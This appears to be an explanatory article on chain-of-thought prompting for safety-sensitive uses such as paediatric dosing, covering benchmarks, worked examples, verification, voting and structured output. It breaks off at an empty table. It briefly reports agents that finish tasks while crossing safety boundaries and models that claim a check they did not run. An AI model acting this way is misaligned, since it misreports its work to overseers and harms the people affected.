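# Chain-of-thought prompting for precision and control in safety-sensitive applications

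## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what would it mean to control a model with it?

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting better answers from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, or shows it solved examples that include such steps. The model then writes its own steps, followed by a conclusion. Researchers at Google named the technique in 2022, when they used it mainly on arithmetic word problems. People have since applied it to work where mistakes do harm, hoping that a model that reasons first will make fewer errors and follow its rules more closely. A study that supports one of these hopes may have no bearing on the other.

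### How written steps can affect an answer

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one. The model then repeats the computation with that token added to the text, so the input for each new token includes everything the model has already written.

Each round involves a fixed amount of computation. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this was partly why models of the time could write a short program but often could not predict its output, which they had to produce in one go. Their remedy was a "scratchpad", where the model writes intermediate results. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and only then gives 86. The model can read the carry from the scratchpad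 instead of working it out again.

A mistake in the written steps can also carry through to the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a problem in which someone cuts four feet of wire into six-inch pieces. A mid-sized Google model wrote that this makes 4 × 6 = 24 pieces and answered 24, but the right answer is 8. The researchers warned that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths".

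### From scratchpads to models that reason by default

Nye and colleagues got their largest gains by training models on examples with scratchpads, but prompting alone also helped. Given four examples in the prompt, a large model evaluated polynomials correctly 20.1% of the time with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one.

Wei and colleagues dropped the training and replaced the formal notation with ordinary sentences. Their prompts contained worked examples, each with a question, the steps to its solution, and the answer. In the best-known one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The steps are that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11. Eight such examples raised the score of PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems. When the examples put the steps after the answer,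 the model did about as well as with no steps, as one would expect if the steps help because the model can use them when it produces the answer. The gains appeared only in very large models, and were small or negative on problems that needed a single step.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the worked examples were not necessary. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. Eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%. They also showed the model what format the answer should take. Without them, the researchers needed a second prompt, which fed the steps back to the model and asked for the answer as a number or a letter.

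In late 2024, developers began training models to reason step by step without being asked. OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, wrote a long reasoning trace (the text of the intermediate steps) before answering. Such models, called reasoning models, are now the norm, and their unprompted reasoning is called built-in thinking. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, thinking is on by default in every Claude model from the Claude 5 generation onward, and users cannot turn it off on several of them. An instruction to think step by step can add less to such a model, but most of what researchers know about the technique comes from models that reasoned only when asked.

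### Three things a deployer may want

Suppose a hospital pharmacy has a model draft dosing notes. The pharmacist needs the dose to be right. The pharmacy's software will reject or misread the note unless it follows a fixed form, say a single number in milligrams and no more than forty words. The hospital also has a safety rule that the model must not propose any dose until someone has recorded the patient's allergies. "Control" here covers a correct answer, an output that meets every stated constraint (a requirement that someone can check, like the word limit), and behaviour that stays within a safety rule. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it might give the right dose in the wrong units, or write a correct, perfectly formatted note before anyone has asked about allergies.

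In the first experiments, a model could find the correct answer but give it in the wrong form. Nye and colleagues asked a model to trace a short Python program line by line and record the final value under the name "output". The model usually kept the program's internal name for the value, "v0", so its accuracy under the original criterion was roughly zero. When the researchers looked for the value under "v0" instead, accuracy was 26.5%, against 11% for a model that predicted the result directly. The change was sensible for a study of computation, but software that read the "output" field would have received nothing. Kojima and colleagues were similarly lenient. If the model replied "probably 375 and 376", their program took 375 as its answer. These early accuracy figures are therefore good evidence about whether steps help a model find the answer, but very weak evidence about whether they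 help it give the answer in the required form.

The two demands can also conflict. The review *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment in which requiring answers in a particular form cut one model's GSM8K accuracy from 93% to 27%.

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, can also complete a task while behaving unsafely. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on workplace tasks. Among the 4,461 runs that crossed a safety boundary set in advance, 97.38% still completed the task, so checking only the finished work would have missed most of these violations. A model can also follow prohibitions reliably but perform less well overall. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on customer-record systems, the model that followed prohibitions most reliably (in 95.2% of the relevant tasks) ranked 14th overall. A system that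 does little can easily avoid breaking rules, so *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) counts rule violations separately from tasks completed safely. It also pairs each risky task with a harmless version that differs in one fact, such as whether someone has given approval.

### What makes an application safety-sensitive

An application is safety-sensitive when its errors are hard or impossible to undo, such as giving a wrong dose, or sending a payment or deleting a file by mistake. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) names healthcare and autonomous systems as areas where a misread instruction could have dire results.

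In safety-sensitive applications, the average score also matters less than the failures it hides. A system that handles 10,000 cases with 99% accuracy gets 100 of them wrong, and if one in ten of those errors injures someone, ten people are hurt. Consistency matters too, because an agent that succeeds in a single demonstration may fail when it repeats the task. *NOMOS* (2026), which places a software gate between an agent and its tools to block forbidden actions, measures consistency by dividing the rate at which an agent succeeds on all five of five attempts by its success rate on a single attempt. On airline customer-service tasks, that ratio was 0.51 without the gate and 0.67 with it.

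Someone must also be able to find out afterwards why the system did what it did. Chain-of-thought prompting could help because it leaves a written record of intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues listed this among its attractions, but cautioned that the steps only suggest how the model might have reached its answer.

### Scoring compliance, and how small failures add up

Most experiments on exact compliance use IFEval, a benchmark built by Zhou and colleagues at Google. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints drawn from 25 types, such as "write 450 to 500 words", "do not use any commas" or "put the entire output in JSON" (a data format that other programs read). *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) calls these constraints "easy to understand but unforgiving". A short program checks each one, so no human or model has to judge the result. This matters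 because a model judge can give a very different result. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave models ten constraints at once. Programs found that 21.3% of the outputs met all ten, while GPT-4o judged that 65.7% did.

IFEval has two scores: the share of all constraints met (per-constraint) and the share of prompts in which the model met every constraint (per-prompt). Under the second, one stray comma can fail the whole prompt. GPT-4 scored 83.57% per constraint and 76.89% per prompt in 2023. The gap is modest because the prompts contain few constraints. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) counts 834 in all, about one and a half per prompt. Zhou and colleagues also report "loose" versions of both scores, which ignore stray formatting marks and an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". The strict per-prompt score is the relevant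 one for output that goes straight into other software.

Real system prompts carry far more than one or two constraints, and then the two scores drift apart. Take a model that meets each of ten constraints 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that it meets all ten is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so nearly one output in five breaks something. To get all ten right 99% of the time, the model would have to meet each one about 99.9% of the time.

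*Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold without assuming that failures are independent. With success rates $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the chance of meeting every constraint lies between $1 - \sum (1 - p_i)$ and the smallest $p_i$. For ten constraints at 98%, the chance ranges from 80%, if no output fails more than one constraint, to 98%, if every output that fails one fails all ten. A related result suggests that failures do cluster to some extent. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten close variants of every IFEval prompt and gave credit only when a model passed all ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on this test. If the ten results were independent, a 95.9% pass rate on each would give a score of about 66%, so some prompts are probably hard in every wording and others easy in nearly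 all.

The larger problem with the simple calculation is the 98% figure, because each constraint is harder to satisfy when others are present. Harada and colleagues tested models with up to ten constraints. Multiplying the success rates of constraints tested one at a time missed the true rate of satisfying all ten by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying rates measured with all ten present missed by only 0.02, so the multiplication itself works. In their coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. The share of programs that ran correctly hardly changed.

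Those models are from 2024. Newer ones can follow more rules before they start making mistakes, but they still make them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. The table compares Claude Sonnet 5's results with what we would expect if each rule's success rate had stayed the same as it was with ten rules.

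| Rules in the prompt | Essays that met every rule | Expected at a constant rate per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% |
| 80 | 0% | 59.9% |

The added rules were simple ones about including or avoiding a particular word, so the difficulty of each rule does not explain the shortfall. Conflict between the rules may be part of the cause. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that instructions conflict more as their number grows. It concluded that adding instructions to a prompt gives little assurance that the model will follow them, which is a problem for deployers who respond to every incident by adding another rule.

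Asking the model to reason first could help, because it gives the model a chance to list the rules, plan around them and check its draft, but nothing in the technique makes it do so. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that treats the subject as a problem of control, observes that a scratchpad keeps intermediate results available but does not constrain or check the move from one step to the next. A model can write down a word limit and then exceed it. Reasoning first may improve correctness, constraint compliance and adherence to safety rules, only some of them, or none. Testing this requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without the reasoning steps, and scoring the three outcomes separately.

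## How are steps and worked examples built into a prompt where mistakes are costly?

A prompt for safety-sensitive work usually combines several devices, each aimed at a different kind of mistake. One small invented case will serve to illustrate them all. A child weighs 18 kg, and a doctor has ordered paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. The pharmacy stocks a liquid with 120 mg in every 5 ml. The dose is 18 × 15 = 270 mg. The liquid holds 120 ÷ 5 = 24 mg in each millilitre, so the nurse should give 270 ÷ 24 = 11.25 ml. (This is an illustration and not dosing advice. A real check would also cover the time since the last dose and the daily maximum.)

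### From a bare prompt to a stepwise one

A bare prompt might read:

> Child, 18 kg, no known allergies. Paracetamol 15 mg/kg by mouth. Suspension 120 mg per 5 ml. How much should we give?

A current model will very probably get the sum right, but the prompt doesn't specify the unit or length of the answer. "How much" could mean milligrams or millilitres, and the reply could be one number or three paragraphs. An easy mistake is to divide 270 by 120 and report 2.25 ml. The 2.25 is the number of 5 ml spoonfuls, so the child would get a fifth of the dose. If the weight were missing, nothing in the prompt would discourage the model from assuming one.

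A stepwise version closes most of these gaps:

> Work out the volume of one dose from the chart below. Follow these steps in order.
> 1. Copy the exact words that give the weight, the allergy status, the dose per kilogram and the strength of the liquid.
> 2. If any of these is missing, has no unit, or appears twice with different values, name the problem and go to step 7.
> 3. Multiply the weight in kg by the dose in mg/kg.
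> 4. Divide the strength in mg by its volume in ml, to get mg per ml.
> 5. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 4.
> 6. Check that the volume times the mg per ml gives back the dose in mg.
> 7. On the last line write "FINAL:" and then only the volume in ml, or "CANNOT TELL".

The fixed order guards against skipped or late checks, such as an allergy check that comes too late to influence the dose. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide to its current models, recommends numbered steps when order or completeness matters. It also warns that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan. A prompt can follow both pieces of advice by listing the things that have to happen, such as the allergy check, and leaving the method of solving the problem to the model. By that standard, a current model needs little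 of what is in steps 3 to 5.

Copying out the source text first helps keep the model from basing its judgement on what charts usually contain, or on the wrong part of a long record. In Anthropic's example, the model acts as a physician's assistant. It first extracts relevant quotations from the patient's records and appointment history, then lists information that bears on the diagnosis. A simple program can also search the chart for each quotation and reject the output if one is missing. This search doesn't show whether the model picked the right passage. A chart may contain both last year's weight and today's, which is why step 2 covers conflicting values.

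Step 2 also allows the model to decline to answer. Without that option, a prompt for a volume is in effect a request for a guess whenever the chart is incomplete. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) suggests telling the model to say when data are insufficient. For output that another program will read, it suggests an empty value, "null", in place of any figure the source does not clearly state.

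The last line separates the answer from the reasoning so that software doesn't pick up the wrong number. The working for this dose contains 18, 15, 270, 24 and 11.25, and a program that took the first number it found, as Kojima and colleagues' program did, would record 18. With a marked final line, the program reads only that line, and a person can still read the working.

Ordinary code should do steps 3 to 6. The whole calculation takes two lines:

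```
dose_mg = weight_kg * mg_per_kg
volume_ml = dose_mg / (strength_mg / strength_ml)
```

Code gives the same result every time, and a programmer can test it before anyone relies on it. It can also reject an implausible weight, apply a maximum dose and round to a volume that a syringe can measure. The model then only has to extract information from notes, such as the current weight from "wt 18kg this am, 17.2 in March". If the hospital's system already stores the weight, the allergies and the drug strength in separate fields, the calculation needs no language model.

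### What matters in a worked example

The third version of the prompt keeps the steps and adds two solved cases:

> Chart: "Weight 12 kg. No known allergies. Paracetamol 15 mg/kg by mouth. Suspension 250 mg per 5 ml."
> Working: 12 × 15 = 180 mg. 250 ÷ 5 = 50 mg per ml. 180 ÷ 50 = 3.6 ml. Check: 3.6 × 50 = 180.
> FINAL: 3.6 ml
>
> Chart: "Weight 40. No known allergies. Paracetamol 15 mg/kg by mouth. Suspension 120 mg per 5 ml."
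> Working: The weight has no unit.
> FINAL: CANNOT TELL

The prompt includes the second case because mistaking pounds for kilograms would be serious. Forty pounds is about 18 kg, so this could be the same child. A model that read 40 as kilograms would calculate 600 mg, or 25 ml, more than twice the right dose.

Examples are good at conveying requirements that the author of the prompt forgot to write down, or would struggle to put into words. An older guide from Anthropic compares two prompts for sorting customer feedback. Without an example, the model gave each complaint one category, even where its own explanation pointed to several, and added a paragraph of commentary. With one solved case in the prompt, it listed several categories where they applied and dropped the commentary. The guide recommends three to five varied examples that include edge cases. (Whether examples can restore constraints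 that reasoning has caused a model to break is a separate matter, for a later section.)

Early experiments found that wrong answers in a prompt's examples did surprisingly little damage. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 combinations of model and prompting method on classification and multiple-choice questions, using examples that had answers but no reasoning steps. Replacing the correct answers with random picks from the permitted ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Using random English words as the answers lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the standard way of prompting, and replacing the example questions with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. So these models relied on the examples mainly for the range of possible answers, the kind of input to expect and the format, rather than to learn how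 to solve the problem.

The same year, two groups asked the question about the steps. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in a set of arithmetic examples. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps add 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtract 35 to get 39. The invalid version first calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, then introduces an unexplained 6, and still ends at 39. The table gives an OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K with each kind of example.

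| Steps in the worked examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but on topic and in order | 39.5% |
| Out of order | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 11.0% |
| None | 15.4% |

When the worked examples in a prompt contained invalid steps, the model kept about four-fifths of its accuracy, and when it reached the right answer, its own steps were nearly always sound. Examples with irrelevant steps did worse than examples with no steps. Invalid steps lowered accuracy by nine points, which is a lot where errors injure people, although the usual summary of these results is that correctness hardly matters.

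Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found that errors in a prompt's worked examples hurt accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Wrong equations in the examples lowered a Google model's score on math problems only from 27.4% to 24.4%. The model also judged whether sentences about sport were plausible, using examples that named a player's sport and the sport to which an action belonged. Putting the wrong sport in these examples cut accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, far below the 71.1% the model scored without any steps. One possible explanation is that the model could already do arithmetic despite the wrong equations, but relied on the examples for how to match players with actions. A hospital's local dosing rules are more like the sports task, since the prompt is the model's only source for them.

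The answer in each example also has to follow from the steps. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) reports a test that shuffled the answers among the examples, so that each set of steps ended in another problem's answer. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 17.0%. In the chocolate example, by contrast, the faulty steps still led to the answer given. Someone maintaining a prompt can create a similar mismatch by changing the numbers in an example without updating its final answer.

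Stronger, more recent models need worked examples less. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that errors in the worked example barely changed GPT-4's results at decoding simple letter-shift ciphers. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that examples no longer improved mathematical reasoning in the stronger open models of the time, though weaker ones still gained. Much of the apparent benefit came from the scoring. Common test software took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples put their answer in a marked box and sometimes wrote more after it. When the researchers scored the boxed answer instead, the prompts without examples did best. The examples had been teaching the models the format that the scoring program expected. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) observed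 in *From Harm to Help* that examples can make reasoning models perform worse by leading them to copy steps from a similar-looking case.

Second, models have become good at picking up rules from examples, including false rules. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts for *When Context Misleads*. In each prompt, every example followed the same pseudoscientific rule, and the wording hinted that the rule was, for example, someone's personal theory. The final question called for the real answer. Among replies that gave either the real answer or the false rule's answer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. In tests on smaller models, removing the examples helped much more than removing the statement of the rule.

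This is compatible with the finding of Min and colleagues, because random answers contain no pattern for a model to follow. A mistake repeated in every example is a pattern, so a typing error in one dose example is less worrying than a template in which every example rounds up, or in which every example uses the stronger suspension and the prompt writer has copied its concentration of 50 mg per ml into the instructions.

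Even correct examples can mislead a model if they are all alike. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small models eight examples that all had the same answer, then asked about cases where the other answer was right. Every model's accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced examples. Including a single exception among the eight raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0% to 42%. These were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and the effect was weaker in at least one chat model that Liu tried in its normal format. The result still suggests that at least one example in the dose prompt should end in "CANNOT TELL", because if they all end in a number, the prompt contains no case where "CANNOT TELL" is the right output.

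Examples should also resemble the real inputs. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary film reviews in a prompt with correctly labelled negated ones, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful". The accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 98.2% to 66.0% on ordinary reviews, while the largest models in the two newest families hardly changed. The pharmacy therefore has reason to draw its examples from the mix of charts it actually sees and to add difficult ones without letting them displace the rest, especially if it runs a small model on its own computers.

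### Checking and revising the draft

Step 6 of the prompt is a self-check, meant to catch mistakes the model can recognise when it looks for them. Anthropic advises asking the model to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, and reports that this catches errors reliably, especially in code and mathematics. The one exception is Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being told. Anthropic recommends deleting the instruction for that model because it leads to needless checking.

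The criteria should be specific, because asking a model to reconsider without a clear test can also lead it to change a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which a reasoning model answered a competition problem correctly with a small thinking budget and incorrectly with a larger one. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly abandoned the correct answer. In one, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, wrote that it should double-check, decided that it had overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. Since the sample contains only answers that went from right to wrong, it doesn't show how often rechecking does more harm than good. But the model in that example had no definite test to apply, such as the one in Step 6, which checks whether 11.25 × 24 equals 270.

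A model can also write "checked" without having checked anything. For agents that handle payments or customer records, Anthropic offers instructions that allow the model to report a check only if a software tool's output showed it before the model acted. The company adds that these instructions can guide the model but can't enforce the rule, so a person should still approve each money transfer.

Splitting the work into separate calls to the model makes the check harder to skip. The first call writes a draft, the second reviews it against the criteria, and the third revises it. Anthropic notes that current models handle most multi-step reasoning within one call, but still recommends separate calls where someone needs to inspect the intermediate output or enforce a sequence. Between calls, ordinary software can look for the quotations, run the dose calculation, and stop the process if either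 fails. Separate calls take longer because each has to wait for the one before, and the reviewing call may approve a draft just because it sounds confident.

Chain-of-verification deals with that last problem. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft using the answers. In the stricter versions, the model answers the questions in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft, so it cannot copy the draft's claims. For the dose check, that prompt might supply only the chart and ask "What is the child's weight, and in what unit?" and "How many milligrams are in 1 ml of this liquid?"

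The researchers tested a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that asked for lists, such as politicians born in a given city. The method raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. It worked because the model was much better at answering a factual question about one person, which it got right about 70% of the time, than at producing a correct list. The method helps less when the draft and the verification questions depend on the same mistaken belief. For example, if the model assumes a "40" with no unit means kilograms when it drafts, it may well do so again when it verifies.

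### Voting over several runs

Self-consistency addresses a different failure, in which a prompt that usually works gives a wrong answer on a particular run. The software picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many reasoning traces, discarding the reasoning, and taking the most common final answer. The idea is that correct reasoning leads to the same answer by different routes, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. With 40 samples per question, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as a volume in ml, so it doesn't work for notes that are worded differently in each sample.

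Suppose each run is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent. The chance that at least three out of five are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.942$$

So voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. If no two wrong answers match, two right answers also beat three wrong ones, and the error rate falls to about 1%.

Real runs are not independent, because they use the same model and the same prompt. If the model gets a case wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. In every row of the table, a single run is right 80% of the time on average, but the rows differ in how difficulty is spread across cases.

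| How often a single run is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 80% on every case | 94% |
| 95% on half the cases, 65% on the other half | 88% |
| Always on four-fifths of the cases, never on the rest | 80% |

Voting doesn't help in the last row, and it can lower accuracy on hard cases. If a single run is right 40% of the time and the wrong runs all give the same answer, a majority vote of five runs is right only 32% of the time.

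Something close to the last row does occur. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which models predicted how individuals would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups the models represented worst. The dose prompt has the same weakness. If the model takes "40" as kilograms every time, five runs will agree on 25 ml.

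A standard formula expresses the loss. If the errors of $n$ voters have an average correlation of $\gamma$, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. *Odds Law* points out that at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, where independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

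The size of the majority still carries information. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how far to trust a split vote. If each voter is right with probability $p$, and the majority leads by $d$ votes, the majority is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

If five runs are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 99.9% of the time, but a 3–2 vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single run. A pharmacy could reasonably send every split vote to a pharmacist, but given Kohli's results, it should not treat a unanimous vote as proof that the answer is right. Weighing the child again would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model, unlike more runs.

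### Structured output and the order of fields

A request for a "FINAL:" line can fail, since the model may add a remark after the number or use the wrong unit. Structured output removes much of that risk. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields that the output must contain and the type of value that each can hold. Before the model produces each token, the software rules out every token that would break the schema, so the model can only choose among the rest. For the dose check, the fields could be, in this order:

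1. `quotes`: the exact words from the chart
2. `problem`: a description of anything missing or unclear, or null
3. `working`: the calculation
4. `volume_ml`: a number, or null

Developers used to get a similar effect by writing the first few characters of the model's reply, such as an opening brace. Starting with its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic no longer supports this at the end of a conversation and directs developers to structured output instead. It also reports that newer models can reliably match a complex schema when simply told to, especially if the software retries after a failure.

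A schema guarantees the form of the output but not its truth. The `volume_ml` field accepts both 2.25 and 11.25. A badly designed schema can also cause errors. If `volume_ml` must be a number, the software will force the model to supply one even when the chart gives no weight, so the schema needs a null option, just as the prompt needed "CANNOT TELL".

The order of the fields matters because the model fills them in from first to last. If `volume_ml` comes first, the model writes the number before any working, and the `working` field becomes a justification after the fact. In an early experiment by Wei and colleagues, steps placed after the answer were about as useful as no steps, which suggests that a `working` field placed after `volume_ml` would do little to improve the answer. The order matters less for a reasoning model, which does its thinking before it starts on the first field.

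Field order is also part of the dispute over whether strict formats make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-text answers with answers in formats such as JSON on several models of the time. Models reasoned worse under format rules, and stricter rules generally did more harm. Strict formats did help on some classification tasks, though, probably because they ruled out invalid answers. One of the largest losses came on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words. It happened because GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasoning in every JSON reply, so it was in effect answering without steps.

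Will Kurt replied for .txt, a company that makes structured-output software, in *Say What You Mean* (2024). Kurt objected that the original study had used different prompts for the free-text and structured conditions, and that the structured prompts gave the model too little information about the expected format. With matched prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structure on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on the last-letter task, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking swapped objects. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and the differences are small. But the reply makes it hard to blame the format itself for all of the losses that Tam and colleagues measured. A deployer who sees accuracy collapse after a change of format, as in the case Kutomanov describes, should first check whether the new format leaves room for the reasoning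 and puts it before the answer.

When the stakes justify a second call, the model can reason in free text in the first call and copy the result into the schema in the second. Tam and colleagues tried this and found that it mostly preserved free-text accuracy. The second call can copy the result incorrectly, but code can catch this by checking that the number in `volume_ml` matches the one on the "FINAL:" line.

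## Why can written steps make an answer more accurate, and on which tasks do they?

Nye and colleagues suspected in 2021 that models failed at some problems because they had to produce the answer in one go. Theorists have since proved versions of this idea, and experiments have shown which tasks it applies to.

### A fixed amount of work per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, and each token can draw on the ones before it. The model can therefore do a lot of parallel work in one pass, but a chain of operations that depend on each other can't be much longer than the stack of layers. Written steps allow longer chains, because each new pass can start from what the model has already written.

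Suppose a ward starts the day with 40 ampoules of a drug and records 3 used, 12 delivered, 5 used and 8 used. A model that writes the total after each entry (37, 49, 44, 36) only has to do one small sum at a time. Addition doesn't strictly require these steps, though. The order of the entries doesn't affect the total, so a transformer can in principle combine them all in a few layers, however long the list.

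Other tasks depend on the order of their steps. Suppose patients A to E are in beds 1 to 5, and the staff swap the patients in beds 1 and 3, then those in beds 3 and 4, then those in beds 1 and 4. Patient A goes from bed 1 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. If the last two swaps happen in the opposite order, A ends up in bed 4. Each swap acts on the arrangement the earlier ones left, and theorists know of no way to compute the result of a long series of swaps in a fixed number of layers.

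Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers from scratch to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. The models solved the task when they wrote out steps, but without steps their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one position out of five. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers also trained models that were given the intermediate positions during training but could not write them down before answering. These models also did badly. When the task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, models did fairly well without steps at moderate lengths, but steps still helped, especially on long lists.

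Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations. To answer directly, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow impractically fast as the problems got longer. With written steps, a small transformer of five layers can evaluate expressions of any length, and one of four layers can solve the equations. The researchers explain this by "effective depth", the longest possible chain of operations, which grows with the length of the working because each written step adds another pass through the layers.

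The number of steps also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can do in principle as the number of steps grows with the input length, $n$.

| Written steps | Problems a transformer can solve in principle |
|---|---|
| None | Those that a shallow, highly parallel circuit can solve |
| About $\log n$ | Few more, if any |
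| About $n$ | Also those that involve tracking one of a fixed set of states, such as the arrangement of the beds |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 10. The theory doesn't give exact numbers, but it suggests that one sentence of reasoning about a long medication record helps little, while writing a line for each entry could help a lot. The last row is mostly of theoretical interest because generating that many steps would usually take too long.

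The steps also have to contain intermediate results. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote a row of dots instead of its working did no better than one that answered immediately. Li and colleagues point out that their theory predicts this, because dots don't record any results. In their proof, each written token records the result of one small operation, which later operations can look up.

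### What the proofs leave open

The positive results show that suitable internal settings exist for a transformer, but they don't show that training will find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the literature concerns what transformers can express, and much less of it concerns what they can learn. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) lists the same gap among its limitations. The proofs also simplify the model. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a token draws equally on some earlier tokens and ignores the rest, whereas real models give all of them varying weights. Most of the negative results depend on unproved conjectures about circuits, though nearly all specialists believe them. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), calls connecting the theory to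 the behaviour of real trained models "a central challenge".

The limits also concern inputs that can grow indefinitely. For any given transformer, there is some number of bed swaps that it can't track without writing out steps, but the theorems don't establish whether that number is five or five thousand. The paracetamol calculation in the previous section has only three operations, so the theory doesn't rule out a large model doing it without written steps.

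The theory also does not guarantee that the steps a model writes will be correct. Feng and colleagues leave aside how a prompt gets a model to produce useful steps. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether an instruction to reason helps a real model on a real task.

### Gains in mathematics, and little elsewhere

If written steps help because they allow longer chains of dependent operations, they should help most with calculation and formal logic, and much less with questions the model can answer from memory. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in the published literature in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with asking for a direct answer, which reported 1,218 comparisons in total.

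| Type of task | Average gain from written steps, in points |
|---|---|
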